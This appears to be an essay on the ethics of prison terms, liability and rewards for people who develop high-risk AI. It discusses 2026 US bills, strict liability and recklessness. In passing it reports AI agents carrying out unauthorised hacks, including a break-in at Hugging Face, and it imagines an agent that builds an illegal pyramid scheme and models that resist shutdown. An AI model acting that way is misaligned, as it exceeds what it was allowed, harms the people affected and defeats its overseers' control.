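# The ethics of personal penalties and rewards for people who develop high-risk AI

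## Who could be penalised or paid, and what has been proposed

Personal penalties and rewards for AI developers target the people behind an AI project, and sometimes their firm, to make the project safer or stop it. A legislature might make executives liable to prison for training a banned model, or offer payment to employees who report the training run. In the autumn of 2026, members of the United States Congress proposed two bills under which people who build AI systems could go to prison.

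In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model in breach of a ban, and the model has so far hurt nobody. A research engineer keeps the training run going and fixes the code when it crashes. She has heard rumours that the model may be over the legal limit, but nobody has shown her the test results. Her team lead has seen the results and has booked the computers for the next run anyway. The chief executive approved the budget and told the regulator that the company was building no such model.

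The chief executive, the engineer or both could be made to pay. The chief executive lied and had the power to stop the project. The engineer had very little power, but the model could not have been built without people like her. It is unclear how much anyone should pay when no one has been harmed yet but millions could die. The money could go to the public treasury, to a fund for people the model may injure later, or to the colleague who reported the others. A government could also offer the engineer enough money to report the run before it finishes.

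### Penalties, rewards and their neighbours

A participant in a high-risk AI project is anyone whose work, decisions or money advance it, including executives, directors, researchers, other staff, investors and the firm itself. A project is high-risk if it carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, of humans losing control over AI, or of human extinction. Some AI company leaders talk openly about this risk. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly".

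A penalty is a burden imposed on someone for breaking a rule, and it expresses blame. A prison term is the clearest example. Many other things cost participants money and are easy to mistake for penalties.

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced legislation for a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, with the proceeds going into a sovereign wealth fund, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Such a tax might cost shareholders far more than any plausible fine but, unlike a fine, it would not imply that they had done anything wrong.

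The AI LEAD Act would let people bring product-liability claims under federal law when an AI system harms them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Compensation is meant to repair the damage, so its size depends on the victim's loss rather than on how badly the company behaved.

Losing a bonus is different again, because nobody need accuse the person of anything. Suppose the team lead's contract promises extra pay if the project passes an outside safety review, and the project fails. He doesn't get the money because he didn't meet the condition. A clawback, in which misconduct or a loss comes to light and the firm recovers pay it has already awarded, is harder to classify. It works as a penalty if the firm is blaming him for hiding the test results, but it only adjusts his pay if the reason is that the whole division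 lost money.

Whether a burden is called a tax or a penalty matters because the two need different justifications. A tax must share costs fairly, while a penalty must fall on someone who broke a rule and deserves blame for it, which is much harder to show for the engineer than for the chief executive.

A reward is money or another benefit offered for reporting, refusing, leaving or working safely. The engineer's ordinary salary does not count and, if anything, discourages these actions, since she earns it by keeping the run going.

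### A ban with prison terms

The most severe proposal is the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. According to their summary, the bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would also cover systems that someone could easily modify to reach human level. Separately, the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models.

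Anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause would face a penalty, so a prosecutor would not have to show that the model hurt anyone or that the attempt succeeded. People could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Much of that burden would fall on shareholders and staff who broke no rule.

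Accounts of the bill differ on who could go to prison. The sponsors' summary and their press release of 23 September, when they introduced the bill, both set out penalties for "any person or entity" and mention no state of mind. The press release appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* gives a narrower account, in which the prison terms and fines could apply to certain company decision-makers, and to unaffiliated individuals, who violate the law recklessly. Recklessness means knowingly disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

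These accounts could both be accurate, since a one-page summary often leaves out qualifications that the legal text contains. The narrower reading is likely, because the description in Tom's Guide is specific enough that it probably reflects the penalty clause. But Tom's Guide is a consumer technology site describing the bill at second hand, so only the bill's own wording can confirm that reading.

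If the penalties can apply to anyone, all three people at the company are exposed. If they apply only to reckless decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals, the chief executive is still exposed, and so is the team lead if a court counts him as a decision-maker. The engineer probably is not, because she makes no important decisions and, as an employee, is affiliated with the company. An amateur who did similar work alone at home could face more legal risk than she does. This result is strange but understandable, because the amateur has no boss to take the blame.

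The bill is similarly unclear about what it forbids, and people who risk 20 years in prison need to know which definition of superintelligence applies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives other criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured computer systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. If meeting any one of these is enough, the ban covers systems that are well short of superhuman. OpenAI's agents arguably met the second criterion in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code.

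### Liability for hacking by AI agents

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. It covers only hacking by AI agents, meaning software that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The news outlet MeriTalk reports that the bill would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. Read literally, that wording attributes the recklessness to the agent. Hawley gave a clearer description in a newspaper article two days before the announcement. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said users would be liable when they deploy agents recklessly.

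Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. "Reason to know" is a lower bar than recklessness. It covers a developer who never considered the risk, if a sensible developer would have noticed it, so she could be blamed for an oversight rather than a choice. In the newspaper article, Hawley had said that prosecutors could charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and do too little about it. The sponsors may have widened the standard since then, or criminal charges may require actual knowledge while civil suits require less.

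Murphy says that the bill "forces the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison time". But the provisions MeriTalk describes refer to operators and developers, and the developer of a large model is normally a company, which cannot go to prison. Murphy's claim therefore holds only if prosecutors can use the criminal provisions against individual executives.

The sponsors of the two congressional bills also give different reasons for them. Sanders and Casar want to prevent a catastrophe. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt or delay development if their technology outran their safeguards, and argues that none of them has taken meaningful steps to do so. Hawley says he does not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, but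 he holds that whoever breaks something should pay for it. Someone who thinks the talk of extinction is nonsense can still accept that principle, which may help explain why a Republican senator was willing to sponsor the bill.

The Hawley–Murphy bill would do very little about the banned training run, at least at first, because training a dangerous model is not hacking. If the model later got into a hospital's computers, the company could face charges and suits. The bill would also let the federal attorney general and the state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence, so the authorities would not always have to wait for damage.

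### Making the firm pay

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation that works on the dangers of AI, proposes a model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make companies that develop the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, but would not penalise individuals. Strict liability requires no proof of fault, so a company would owe the victims compensation even if it had taken every conceivable precaution.

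The institute's argument is mostly about evidence. To win an ordinary negligence suit, a victim must show what the company did wrong, but the company made the relevant choices about design, training and safety where the victim couldn't see them. The law already makes people who blast or store explosives pay for the damage they cause, even if they were careful. The institute wants the same rule for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

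Liability would begin only at high thresholds:

- the death of 100 or more people
- serious injury to 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- property damage of $1 billion or more

The count covers a single event or any 12-month period. These thresholds include more than catastrophic risk as defined above, since a billion dollars in property damage would qualify even with no deaths.

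If several frontier developers worked on the model, a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them, and the developers would split it according to how much each contributed to the harm. A company that releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by other people's versions of it. Universities, end users and businesses that only deploy a model would be exempt, and a frontier developer could not use contracts to shift the cost to them.

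Most of this is compensation, but the bill also lets an attorney general seek civil penalties. These differ in kind from compensation because they express blame, while strict liability does not require fault. The scheme is also limited in the worst outcomes, because a lawsuit needs surviving plaintiffs and a defendant with money. The institute says that a frontier failure could do damage that no victim, deployer or insurer could absorb, and the developer's own assets seem unlikely to cover much more.

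The engineer, the team lead and the chief executive would pay nothing under this bill unless the company passed the cost on to them.

California has already considered firm-level liability. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have let the state attorney general hold developers liable if their models threatened public safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* reports that many prominent researchers supported the bill, while Meta, OpenAI and industry groups opposed it. Newsom objected that it would give the public a "false sense of security" and did not distinguish enough between different uses of AI.

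### The proposals side by side

Two other proposals are meant to help detect offences. A government could pay whistleblowers, such as the engineer in the example. Or it could adopt fine-insured bounties, under which an insurer pays the offender's fine to whoever proves the offence. Both need an underlying rule to enforce, such as the ban Sanders and Casar want.

| Proposal | Who is liable | For what conduct | With what fault | What sanction | Who enforces | Status in December 2026 |
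|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar, September 2026) | "Any person or entity" in the sponsors' summary; certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals, according to Tom's Guide | Violating or trying to get around the ban or the pause | None stated in the summary; recklessness, according to Tom's Guide | Up to 20 years in prison; fines; forced dissolution of companies; forfeiture of assets | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, with federal prosecutors for criminal cases | Introduced on 23 September; not law |
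| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy, October 2026) | Operators and developers of AI agents | Running agents that hack; failing to build reasonable safeguards against hacking | Operators: knowledge and recklessness. Developers: knowledge or reason to know | Criminal and civil liability; court orders to stop | Federal prosecutors; federal and state attorneys general | Announced on 1 October; not law |
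| Firm-level strict liability (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) | Frontier AI developers only | Developing or releasing a model that causes catastrophic harm | None | Compensation; civil penalties | Victims, including in class actions; attorneys general | Model text for legislatures to adopt |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Whoever broke the underlying rule | The violation that the informant reports | Whatever the rule requires | The rule's own penalty; the informant receives money | Public officials, with help from insiders | An existing practice in US securities law; an option for AI |
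| Fine-insured bounties | Whoever broke the underlying rule | Any offence that a bounty hunter can prove | Whatever the rule requires | A fine, which an insurer covers and the bounty hunter receives | Private bounty hunters, before a court | A theoretical scheme |

None of the first three proposals clearly targets rank-and-file employees, but a bill that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans to introduce does. Crowell & Moring, citing news reports, say that his Human Control Over AI Act would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. This bill seems to pose the greatest risk to the engineer if she switched off a safety check because her team lead told her to.

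### Where the bills stand after the midterms

Neither congressional bill has become law. The Sanders–Casar bill was introduced in both chambers in September and remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide. It is less clear whether the Hawley–Murphy bill has been introduced. Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that the senators "announced" it, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to start again.

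The proposals would start again in a more receptive Congress. Democrats won majorities in the November midterm elections, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for laws on the safety of frontier models. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, has published a framework that builds on the Sanders–Casar proposal. In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI development should count as a national emergency.

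That doesn't make personal penalties likely. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill. The leading ideas it listed were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory incident reports, transparency rules, and a "kill switch" for shutting systems down. The list included neither prison for executives nor rewards for informants. President Trump could also veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

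Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. He regards the industry as critical to competition with other countries and as an engine of the American stock market, according to the Associated Press. He prefers what he calls self-policing, and in September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six large technology companies that provides for internal and external auditors. At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, dismissed the accord's "morally binding" pledge as unenforceable (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He seems clearly right, since companies could simply stop feeling bound by it. But this shows only that the accord is weak, and many measures short of prison are stronger than a voluntary pledge.

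Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House during the autumn, gave a reason similar to the president's. When a Democratic colleague asked him in September to call lawmakers back to Washington to pass AI rules, he refused to rush, saying that Congress must not smother American innovation or the country would "lose the race to China". He was talking about AI rules in general, not either bill. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, did address the Sanders–Casar bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI a "profound mistake" that would mean forgoing medical breakthroughs, scientific research, higher productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026).

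The sponsors have a partial answer on China, since their bill would make it American policy to seek an international ban, though China might not agree to one. The bill also has supporters inside the industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer, endorsed it. Depending on how far the bill's penalties reach, people in jobs like theirs could face prison.

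Trump, Johnson and ITIF all object to restricting AI, but their objections don't address who should be punished for breaking a restriction. If ITIF is right that a ban would do more harm than good, there is no good case for imprisoning anyone under it, including the engineer. Someone who thinks the ban is justified still has to decide whether the engineer should go to prison for a training run that has so far harmed nobody.

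## Punishing people for creating a risk before any harm

The engineer, the team lead and the chief executive have not harmed anyone yet. Neither have most drunk drivers, and courts punish drunk drivers all the time. The argument for treating AI developers in a similar way has four premises:

1. Imposing a grave and unjustified risk on people wrongs them, even if no harm follows.
2. Some AI development imposes such a risk.
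3. Nobody can punish anyone after an extinction, so the law has to act earlier.
4. The people involved know about the risk.

If all of these premises are true, it can be just to penalize people before any harm occurs. The premise about AI is the hardest to establish, and the premise about knowledge is true of only some people in an AI company.

### How endangerment offences work

An endangerment offence is the crime of creating a serious risk, whether or not harm follows. To convict a drunk driver, a prosecutor has to prove that she drove with a blood alcohol level over the limit, but not that she was likely to hit anyone. An experienced drinker who drives over the limit on an empty road may be less dangerous than a sober teenager in heavy traffic, but the drinker is still guilty.

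The political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) explains in *Endangering humanity* that drink-driving laws forbid a type of conduct, so the prosecutor only needs to show that the driver's act belongs to that type. Legislators set the alcohol limit by looking at how often drivers at various blood alcohol levels kill people and deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Other endangerment offences have no numerical limit. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on for their criminal laws, makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. The prosecutor has to prove both the danger and the defendant's recklessness.

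A legislature could forbid AI training runs above a fixed size, or it could forbid anyone from recklessly creating a catastrophic risk with AI. A fixed limit is easier to obey, and violations are easier to prove in court, but a general offence covers dangers that legislators didn't foresee.

An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news outlet, applies the drunk-driving standard to OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors. It sets extinction aside and focuses on disasters it presents as more likely, such as an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls or falsifies the data from a drug trial. People who find talk of extinction silly can therefore still accept the argument. But the article alternates between punishing companies that test without safeguards and punishing them "if they mess up". Only the first matches drunk-driving law, which punishes people even if they haven't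 caused any harm.

The analogy with drunk driving is weakest when legislators have to set the limit. Records of many crashes let them estimate how much a given amount of alcohol raises a driver's risk of crashing, but there are no comparable data linking the size of a training run to the risk of extinction.

### Testing the four premises

Someone might deny that creating a risk wrongs anybody if no harm results. Suppose a company carries out a dangerous training run and nothing goes wrong. A farmer in Peru who never heard about it has lost no money, health or sleep, so it is hard to see what he could complain about.

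People can wrong someone without harming him. If a woman loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger, but the gun only clicks, he wakes up unharmed. Almost everyone would still say that she had wronged him and that the police should arrest her. In December 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that AI companies' attempt to build superintelligence was like Russian roulette.

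Sober drivers also put other people at risk, but few people think they should be jailed for it. McKinnon treats ordinary driving differently because drivers impose the risk on one another. The premise covers only grave and unjustified risks, so it is very hard to deny. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether the risk from AI is unjustified. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer may think that benefit justifies a small chance of catastrophe.

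Does AI development impose a grave risk at all? Nobody can give a reliable probability, but McKinnon thinks that we can often tell that some conduct has made a disaster more likely without knowing by how much. She borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, who says that we should ignore the exact probability when a case has these features:

- The possible loss is massive.
- The loss is likely enough to matter, because we understand well how it would come about and the conditions for it are building up.
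- Preventing it would not cost too much, given the size of the loss and our other needs.

Climate change meets the conditions of this test fairly well, since the physics of greenhouse gases is well understood. AI clearly meets the condition about massive loss, but it is harder to show that it meets the condition about likelihood. McKinnon lists AI among the technological catastrophes, for which she thinks we have far less evidence and reliable theory than for environmental ones. Whether AI meets the cost condition is also disputed, because a ban might delay medicines that would save many lives.

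The evidence has improved since McKinnon wrote in 2017. By late 2026, the Associated Press reported, frontier models had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had authorised. So one part of the feared mechanism is real: AI systems can do serious things that their developers never approved. This is decent evidence that AI could cause the kind of disaster the Common Dreams article describes, but much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone, a claim that still rests mostly on theory and expert judgement.

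Even so, the probability of harm doesn't have to be high. If a training run has a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected death toll is eight million. But a one in a billion chance still gives eight expected deaths, and banning everything with that level of risk might rule out much of physics. Shue's minimum likelihood prevents this. The premise is also only that *some* AI development is too risky, which is easier to believe of a model that has failed its safety tests than of the whole industry.

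Nobody could be punished after human extinction, because there would be no judges and no defendants. The threat of punishment would be useless too, since a developer who expected to die with everyone else would have nothing more to fear from a court. Prosecutors could still bring charges after a disaster that killed a million people, so punishment is impossible only after the very worst outcomes.

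A more serious difficulty is that officials can act early without punishing anyone. They can inspect laboratories, require licences, seize computers and ask a court to stop a training run, and none of this involves blame. Someone could accept everything so far and still want only these measures.

But the measures work only if people cooperate or get caught. The chief executive in the example told the regulator that his company wasn't building such a model, and an inspector can't seize computers if she doesn't know what they are being used for. So even a mostly preventive system needs penalties for people who lie to regulators or defy their orders. This reply is a much weaker argument for punishing people for risky research that nobody had forbidden.

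The remaining premise concerns what each participant knew about this particular project. Having heard that AI might be dangerous isn't enough, just as having heard that cars kill people doesn't make every driver reckless. The team lead saw the test results, but the engineer only heard rumours, so the premise is doubtful in her case. However, she couldn't protect herself by refusing to open the report. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to criminal liability for AI, explains that prosecutors can sometimes prove a guilty state of mind by showing that a defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts.

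### Postericide

McKinnon wants to make this sort of conduct an international crime, which she calls postericide. A person commits it by intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity", even if nobody dies.

The forbidden act is conduct of a type that creates or worsens an "extinction mechanism", a process that would wipe out humanity if it continued, whether gradually or in a single event. Humanity is near extinction when such a process is under way, however many people are alive. A few thousand people could be safe if a benign AI looked after their habitat, while eight billion would be near extinction the day before a physics experiment destroyed the Earth.

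A person is guilty only if she creates the danger intentionally or recklessly. She attacks her victims if she means to create the danger, and endangers them if she creates it for other reasons while knowing that it is impermissible. Nearly everyone at an AI company who might be guilty would be guilty of endangerment, since they want money, fame or a cure for cancer and would be horrified by human extinction.

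McKinnon thinks that only large organisations, such as states and multinational companies, are likely to be able to do something on this scale. International courts try individuals, though, so prosecutors would need a principle that connects a leader to what the organisation did. In The New Institute's interview *What is hope to you?*, she argues that certain agents are vicariously liable for the conduct of large collectives, meaning they answer for what others did. She does not blame ordinary people whose daily activities add to global warming.

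One of her examples closely resembles the AI case. A fossil fuel company quietly pays for research into cooling the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, which neither national nor international rules cover. The company eventually deploys the technology and temperatures stabilise, but greenhouse gases keep building up. Then a financial crash destroys the company, the spraying stops, and total warming rises rapidly to seven degrees or more. She doesn't say who would be guilty or when the risk became serious enough to be criminal, and a prosecutor in an AI case would have to answer both questions.

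McKinnon bases the crime of postericide on human security, meaning people's lasting access to basic goods such as safety, food and health. Near extinction would ruin this security for people who are already alive and for their children. The crime therefore does not depend on the idea that human extinction is bad in itself, or bad for people who will never exist, and a court could convict someone of it without taking a position on the value of future generations.

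International criminal law has no crimes of endangerment, and McKinnon says that all its offences require intention. The negotiators of the International Criminal Court's founding treaty rejected recklessness as a basis for guilt in almost all cases. This is a big practical obstacle, but it doesn't show that an international crime of endangerment would be unjust, since national laws have long punished reckless endangerment.

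A different objection follows from the philosopher Larry May's theory of crimes against humanity. On his view, the victims must suffer because they belong to a smaller group, such as a religion or an ethnic group, but extinction would threaten everyone alike. McKinnon replies that this requirement is the weakest part of May's theory, and that widespread violations of basic rights should be enough. She seems clearly right, since it would be very odd for international law to criminalize killing part of humanity but not endangering all of it.

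*International criminal law and the future of humanity* proposes an alternative crime, omnicide, which covers only the intentional destruction of humanity. Omnicide fits existing law better and would apply to a terrorist who used AI to design a plague, but it would apply to almost no one who builds AI for a living.

McKinnon admits that her proposal leaves open what should excuse a defendant, how to count separate dangers, and what the punishment should be. She also worries that the law might lead rich and powerful people to hide what they are doing, which could make the danger worse. In the interview with The New Institute, she says that international criminal law "notoriously lacks teeth" and that its real value is to express ideals, much as the concept of genocide has entered our moral thinking even though most architects of genocide never stand trial. Expressing ideals may matter a lot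 over fifty years, but it won't stop a training run that starts next month.

### Desert and deterrence

The two usual reasons for punishing someone are that she deserves it and that the threat of punishment will deter others. They often lead to the same conclusion, but not always.

Suppose two people drive home equally drunk along the same road. One hits and kills a child who runs out in front of the car, and the other gets home safely. They made the same choice, and only luck made the outcomes different. If people deserve punishment for their choices, the second driver deserves some too, and so does a developer whose reckless training run happened to cause no harm. Many people feel that the driver who killed a child deserves more punishment, but they can still agree that the other driver deserves some.

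Deterrence is an appealing reason to punish people for creating a risk of extinction, because the threat of punishment can only work before the extinction happens. But deterrence needs limits, because without them it would be a reason to threaten the engineer's sister with prison if that were the surest way to stop the engineer. It also can't justify a penalty that doesn't change anyone's behaviour, and whether personal penalties do is an empirical question.

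The philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that preventing crime justifies having a system of punishment, but that the system may punish only people who have broken the law. His view is the most plausible one here too, if we add that nobody should go to prison without being at fault. Punishing someone before any harm occurs is therefore justified only if the person is culpable and there is evidence that the penalty will prevent harm.

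A researcher who sincerely believes that superintelligence will save humanity is the difficult case, because she may be both the person society most needs to stop and the hardest to blame.

### A chief executive who estimates a one in four chance of disaster

Under the Model Penal Code, a defendant is reckless only if he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Disregarding it must also have been a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would have acted in his situation, given the purpose of his conduct and what he knew.

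Dario Amodei's public estimate of a one in four chance was about the future of AI in general, not what his own company's models would do, and it doesn't show that he has committed a crime. The example here is therefore an imaginary chief executive who gives the same estimate and keeps building more powerful models.

A 25% risk certainly looks *substantial*, since Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver carries only a one in six risk. But the legal test is how much risk comes from this defendant's conduct. If ten companies contributed equally, his share would be about 2.5 percentage points. Some of that might be the risk of outcomes such as dictatorship, which are terrible but don't kill everyone. If only a tenth of his share is the risk of extinction, that is a chance of one in 400, or 20 million expected deaths. A sensible court would call that substantial, since even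 a small chance matters when the harm is so large.

It is easy to show that he was *conscious* of some risk, because he said so in public. His safety research doesn't change this, since he can take precautions and still knowingly run the risk that remains. But his public estimate doesn't prove that he knew of a danger in a particular model.

That difference seems to matter in practice. Just Security describes the case of Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour in San Francisco after about 30 incidents in which they had threatened people or other dogs or got out of control. She had ignored repeated warnings, and a jury convicted her of second-degree murder. By contrast, when a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, and declined to charge the company or its engineers. In Indiana, prosecutors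 charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives had known the fuel tank was dangerous and saved money instead of fixing it, but the jury acquitted the company.

Someone died in each of these cases, and it was still hard to hold the manufacturers responsible. A prosecutor with a one-in-four estimate and no victims would probably have a harder time. Test results showing a particular model resisting shutdown would help her much more than the estimate.

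Carrying on may be a *gross departure* from what a law-abiding person would do, since most people who thought their work had a real chance of helping to kill everyone would stop, or at least ask for permission. The chief executive will point out that his competitors do the same thing and that the government encourages them. This isn't a complete answer, because a whole industry can be reckless, but a jury might well accept it. He couldn't make this argument if there were a ban, because law-abiding people obey bans.

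The remaining question is whether the risk is *unjustifiable*, and he has two good arguments that it isn't.

### "Others would build it less safely"

The chief executive might say his company makes the world safer. Suppose the chance of extinction is 25% with his company in the race and 30% without it, because his competitors are more careless. Then quitting the race would raise the chance by five percentage points, which amounts to 400 million expected deaths. If he is right, it is very hard to see why anyone should punish him for staying.

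The Model Penal Code has a defence for cases like this, often called the choice of evils. It excuses conduct that would otherwise be a crime if the defendant believed it was necessary to avoid a greater harm.

The argument depends on how large the risk is with and without the developer's company, and he isn't a good judge of this because he gets rich if he stays. His company also affects its competitors, who may hurry to keep up with it, copy its methods or hire its staff. If these effects are large enough, the risk could be 30% with the company and 25% without it. Several companies can also claim to be the safest, and they can't all be right. Since he puts everybody else at risk, it seems fair to ask him for evidence.

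The chief executive also has to show that building the model was necessary. A man who has had four drinks might take the car keys from a friend who has had eight and drive them both home. The roads are safer than if his friend had driven, but he could have called a taxi. Similarly, the chief executive could study existing models or campaign for regulation. His best reply is that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so a company can't learn to deal with those dangers without building such models. This reply has some merit, but it supports building the models for research much more than selling them to millions of people.

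The Code also excludes the defence where the legislature has plainly ruled it out. A ban on superintelligence would presumably do this, because it would apply to his careless competitors too. He could report any who broke it. His argument is strongest when the competitor is a laboratory in a country with no ban. But even then, it supports changing the law or starting a project under government control, rather than letting each company decide for itself when the ban applies.

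A defendant charged with recklessness can't use the choice-of-evils defense if he recklessly helped create the situation that forced him to choose. This could be a problem for a developer who started the AI race and now says he has to compete in it.

The defence might well succeed where there is no ban and the company has good evidence that it is safer, but the defence should almost always fail under a ban. An ordinary employee who says that someone else would do her job is making a different claim.

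### "Experts disagree about the risk"

The chief executive could also point out that many experts think the risk is tiny, and ask how following their advice can be grossly wrong.

This isn't much help to someone who puts the risk at one in four. An engineer who thinks a bridge has a one in four chance of collapsing can't open it to traffic just because a colleague is more optimistic. The colleague's opinion should matter only if it changes the engineer's mind. Disagreement is also a reason for caution. If someone equally trusts experts who put the risk at 10% and experts who put it at zero, his own estimate should be about 5%, which is still far too high for something that could kill everyone.

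The defence works much better for an executive who sincerely agrees with the optimists. He isn't aware of a substantial risk, so he isn't reckless, though he may be negligent. An executive who speaks frankly about the danger is therefore easier to convict than one who has never taken it seriously, even if the second runs a much more dangerous laboratory. That is a bad result, and it gives executives a reason to keep their worries to themselves.

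A legislature could avoid some of this by using the "reason to know" standard, as the Hawley–Murphy bill does for developers. A better solution is to make the offence more specific. If the law forbids training runs above a certain size, the prosecutor has to prove that the executive knew the size of the run or recklessly ignored it, but not that he expected a catastrophe. Experts can agree about how much computing a company used, even though they disagree wildly about whether AI will kill everyone. Legislators would consider that disagreement when deciding whether to have the limit, so a jury wouldn't have to resolve it.

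### Strict-liability offences

Fault can also be hard to find when an AI system does something nobody expected. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make him lots of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to do the physical work. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the hired workers may not know what they are part of. The agent isn't a legal person, so nobody is guilty. Krook thinks this is unjust to victims and removes deterrence, and wants developers to face strict-liability offences for public harm and systemic risks.

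*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an essay about OpenAI's hacking incident, proposes that whoever deploys an AI model should be criminally liable for what it does, as if they had done it themselves. If the crime requires intent, the court would consider whether the AI had it. The essay argues that companies will spend money on preventing harm if they are fully responsible for it, but on paperwork if they only have to avoid blame.

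One reader of the essay adds what may be the best argument for strict liability. If guilt depends on what a company knew, a company that looks for dangers in its own models produces evidence against itself, so it may decide not to look. Under strict liability, not knowing about the dangers is no defense, so the company has a strong reason to look for them.

Another reader objects that if his dog bites someone, he should pay the medical bills, but it would be "frankly deranged" to treat him as though he had bitten the victim himself. This seems right. To convict someone of a crime is to declare publicly that they did wrong. If a developer took every reasonable precaution, that declaration would be false, and nobody should go to prison because of it. Requiring companies to pay compensation even when they are not at fault, as the Future of Life Institute's bill does, gives them the same reason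 to look for dangers without falsely accusing anyone.

The essay's defender replies that courts would mostly fine companies and would rarely send chief executives to prison. Another reader points out that it is then unclear why the liability has to be criminal at all. Companies would get fines, while a person who ran a model on her own could go to prison unless she had set up a company first.

A more modest kind of strict liability doesn't punish the blameless. In many places, a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a drunk driver knew she was over the limit. But she knew she had been drinking and chose to drive, so she took the risk of being over it. A company that deliberately trains a model close to the legal limit takes the same kind of risk, and if it goes over by mistake, a fine seems fair. The engineer didn't take that risk, because he didn't choose the size of the training run and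 couldn't check it.

### Fair warning

People can obey only rules that already exist. The United States Constitution forbids Congress and the states from making an act a crime after someone has done it. The new bills therefore couldn't punish anyone for AI models that companies have already trained. American courts also strike down criminal laws too vague for ordinary people to tell what they forbid.

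Extinction Bounties, a website that proposes letting bounty hunters collect fines from people who develop dangerous technology, says the exact details of what counts as an offence "can, and probably should, be left a little fuzzy". It appears to allow existing AI models and products built around them, but calls training an even more powerful model "probably fine-worthy". The page is still under construction and may become more specific, though "probably should" suggests that the vagueness is deliberate.

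This would matter less if the penalties were small. The same page says that a fine equal to all the money in the world might be lenient, and it describes a scenario in which the entire staff of an uninsured laboratory is imprisoned for life. Suppose the engineer's company is training a model that is better than any existing model at programming and worse at biology. She has no way to find out whether it counts as more powerful before someone accuses her. The enforcers would in effect decide, and a bounty hunter earns more from a broad reading of the rule than from a narrow one.

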